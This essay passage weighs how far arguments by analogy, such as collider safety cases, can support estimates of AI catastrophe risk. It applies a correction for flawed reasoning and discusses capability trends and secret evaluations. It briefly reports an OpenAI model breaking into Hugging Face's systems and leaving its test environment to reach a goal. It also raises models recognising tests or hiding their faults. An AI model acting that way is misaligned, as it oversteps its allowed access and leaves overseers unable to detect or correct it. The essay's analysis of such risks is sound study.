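The legal study *The Black Hole Case* (2009) is more sceptical. The 2003 safety report relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate, while the 2008 report relied mostly on cosmic rays. The supporting research depended on eight white dwarfs, yet a CERN committee described the result as "proof". The new argument strengthened the safety case, but the change also suggests that the earlier argument was less conclusive than it sounded.

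### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues express the full risk as a sum:

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, which accounts for almost all of the danger and makes the overall risk about a thousand times the reported figure.

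Serious mistakes are more common than one in a billion. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

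The safety case for an earlier American collider, the RHIC, also had a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without considering that only survivors can look for evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this when the collider had been running for five years, and they repaired the argument using the age of the Earth. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before many disasters had time to happen. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

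Kent had a different criticism of the RHIC safety case. He argued that people mistook a bound on the risk for an estimate of it. A bound is only an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. One team calculated that the chance of catastrophe in ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Over that time, the same bound would allow a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Another team had written that bounds as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and removed such remarks after Kent objected. He recommended agreeing on an acceptable risk before an experiment, with the help of experts who have no stake in it.

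Extreme precision does not help if the assumptions are uncertain. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a CERN physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ (a one followed by forty zeros). Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. A second argument helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had three arguments, since a dangerous black hole would have to avoid evaporating, lose its electric charge, and have left dense stars intact.

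The same calculation applies to estimates about AI. Only the first row of the table and Andrew Ng's figure of 1 in 10 million come from published sources.

| Case | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example from Ord and colleagues | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Ng's figure | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 1% | About 1 in 1,000 |
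| A moderate forecast | 10% | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| A very pessimistic forecast | 95% | 20% | 5% | 77% |

Allowing for mistakes greatly raises a tiny estimate of the risk, barely changes a moderate one, and lowers a very high one. It therefore counts against both MIRI's confidence that disaster is almost certain and Ng's confidence that it is very unlikely. People can dispute the invented inputs, but to defend Ng's original figure they would need to be almost certain that his argument contains no serious error.

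Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that nobody has suggested how a pencil could do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. For AI, people have proposed mechanisms in some detail. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the worry about tiny probabilities doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. It also answers the complaint that these probabilities lack objective support by pointing out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large trials to draw on either. When people have to make a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to use rough expert judgment.

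### What can take the place of analogy?

Researchers can also study AI systems directly, by testing how they behave, measuring how fast they improve and investigating incidents. This evidence is better than a comparison with asteroids or atomic bombs because it concerns AI. But any conclusion about a system that nobody has built yet still requires an argument by analogy from today's systems.

The argument from less capable AI systems to more capable ones is weaker than the argument from cosmic rays. The physicists could point to natural collisions more energetic than any they planned, but AI developers can't observe a system more capable than the next one they will build. They also lack a theory, like the physics of protons, that they could use to predict which properties will stay the same.

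A behavioural test can show that a system is able to do something dangerous, or that it misbehaves in a given situation. If the next model is trained in a similar way, the result is a reasonable first guess about that model too. The guess is less reliable if the new model is better at recognising tests or hiding its faults.

Trends are the most direct evidence about future capabilities. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete about half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that they were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new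 set of harder tasks.

The choice between these rates greatly changes the forecast. Starting from 27 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 270 hours after one year and 2,700 after two, which is more than a year of full-time work. A doubling time of seven months gives about 90 hours after one year and 290 after two. We can't tell from a trend how long it will last, so choosing which years to extrapolate from is another reference-class problem.

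In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) shows how quickly a forecast can look wrong. In January, she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. But METR had too few long tasks to measure that model well, so the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although the newer tasks are harder and the figures are not strictly comparable.

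It is also unclear what the trend measures. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. Going from one hour to two and from 20 hours to 40 are both doublings, but nobody knows whether they are equal improvements. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. A trend in ability also gives no information about a model's aims, so a model that can do a year's work unaided might do exactly what people ask.

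Some of the most relevant evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that naively extrapolating from the assessment would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he listed ways this could be wrong, including errors in the estimates and unexpected bottlenecks. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning as physicists could check the collider reports.

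An incident can show that something is possible. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, it showed that AI systems can leave their test environments to reach a goal. METR's investigation of how the AI agents involved behaved, reasoned and worked together is more informative than the break-in alone. But one incident cannot show how often such things happen, and this one took place with safeguards switched off. The record of incidents also has a gap like the one in the record of extinctions. It includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it would look reassuring if a system were good at hiding its failures.

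Researchers could reduce some of this uncertainty by using results from older models to predict how each new one will behave, publishing the predictions before the model appears, and then checking them. If the predictions were repeatedly right, that would be evidence that the properties they rely on carry over from one generation to the next. Repeated failure would show that even a comparison between neighbouring models is unreliable, and a comparison with aircraft or medicines could then hardly predict AI's behaviour any better.

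### Questions for a new comparison

1. What exactly is the conclusion: that the danger is large, that people should act early, or that they should adopt a particular rule?
2. Which feature of the familiar case produces that result, and what evidence is there that advanced AI shares it?
3. What is the most damaging difference, and is there another case in which that difference disappears?
4. How much would the estimate change with a different but equally reasonable reference class?
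5. Is the familiar case more extreme than the AI system in question, as cosmic rays are more energetic than a collider, or less extreme?
6. How likely is it that the argument contains a serious mistake, and how great would the danger be if it did?
7. What could researchers observe in the next AI model that would count against the comparison?
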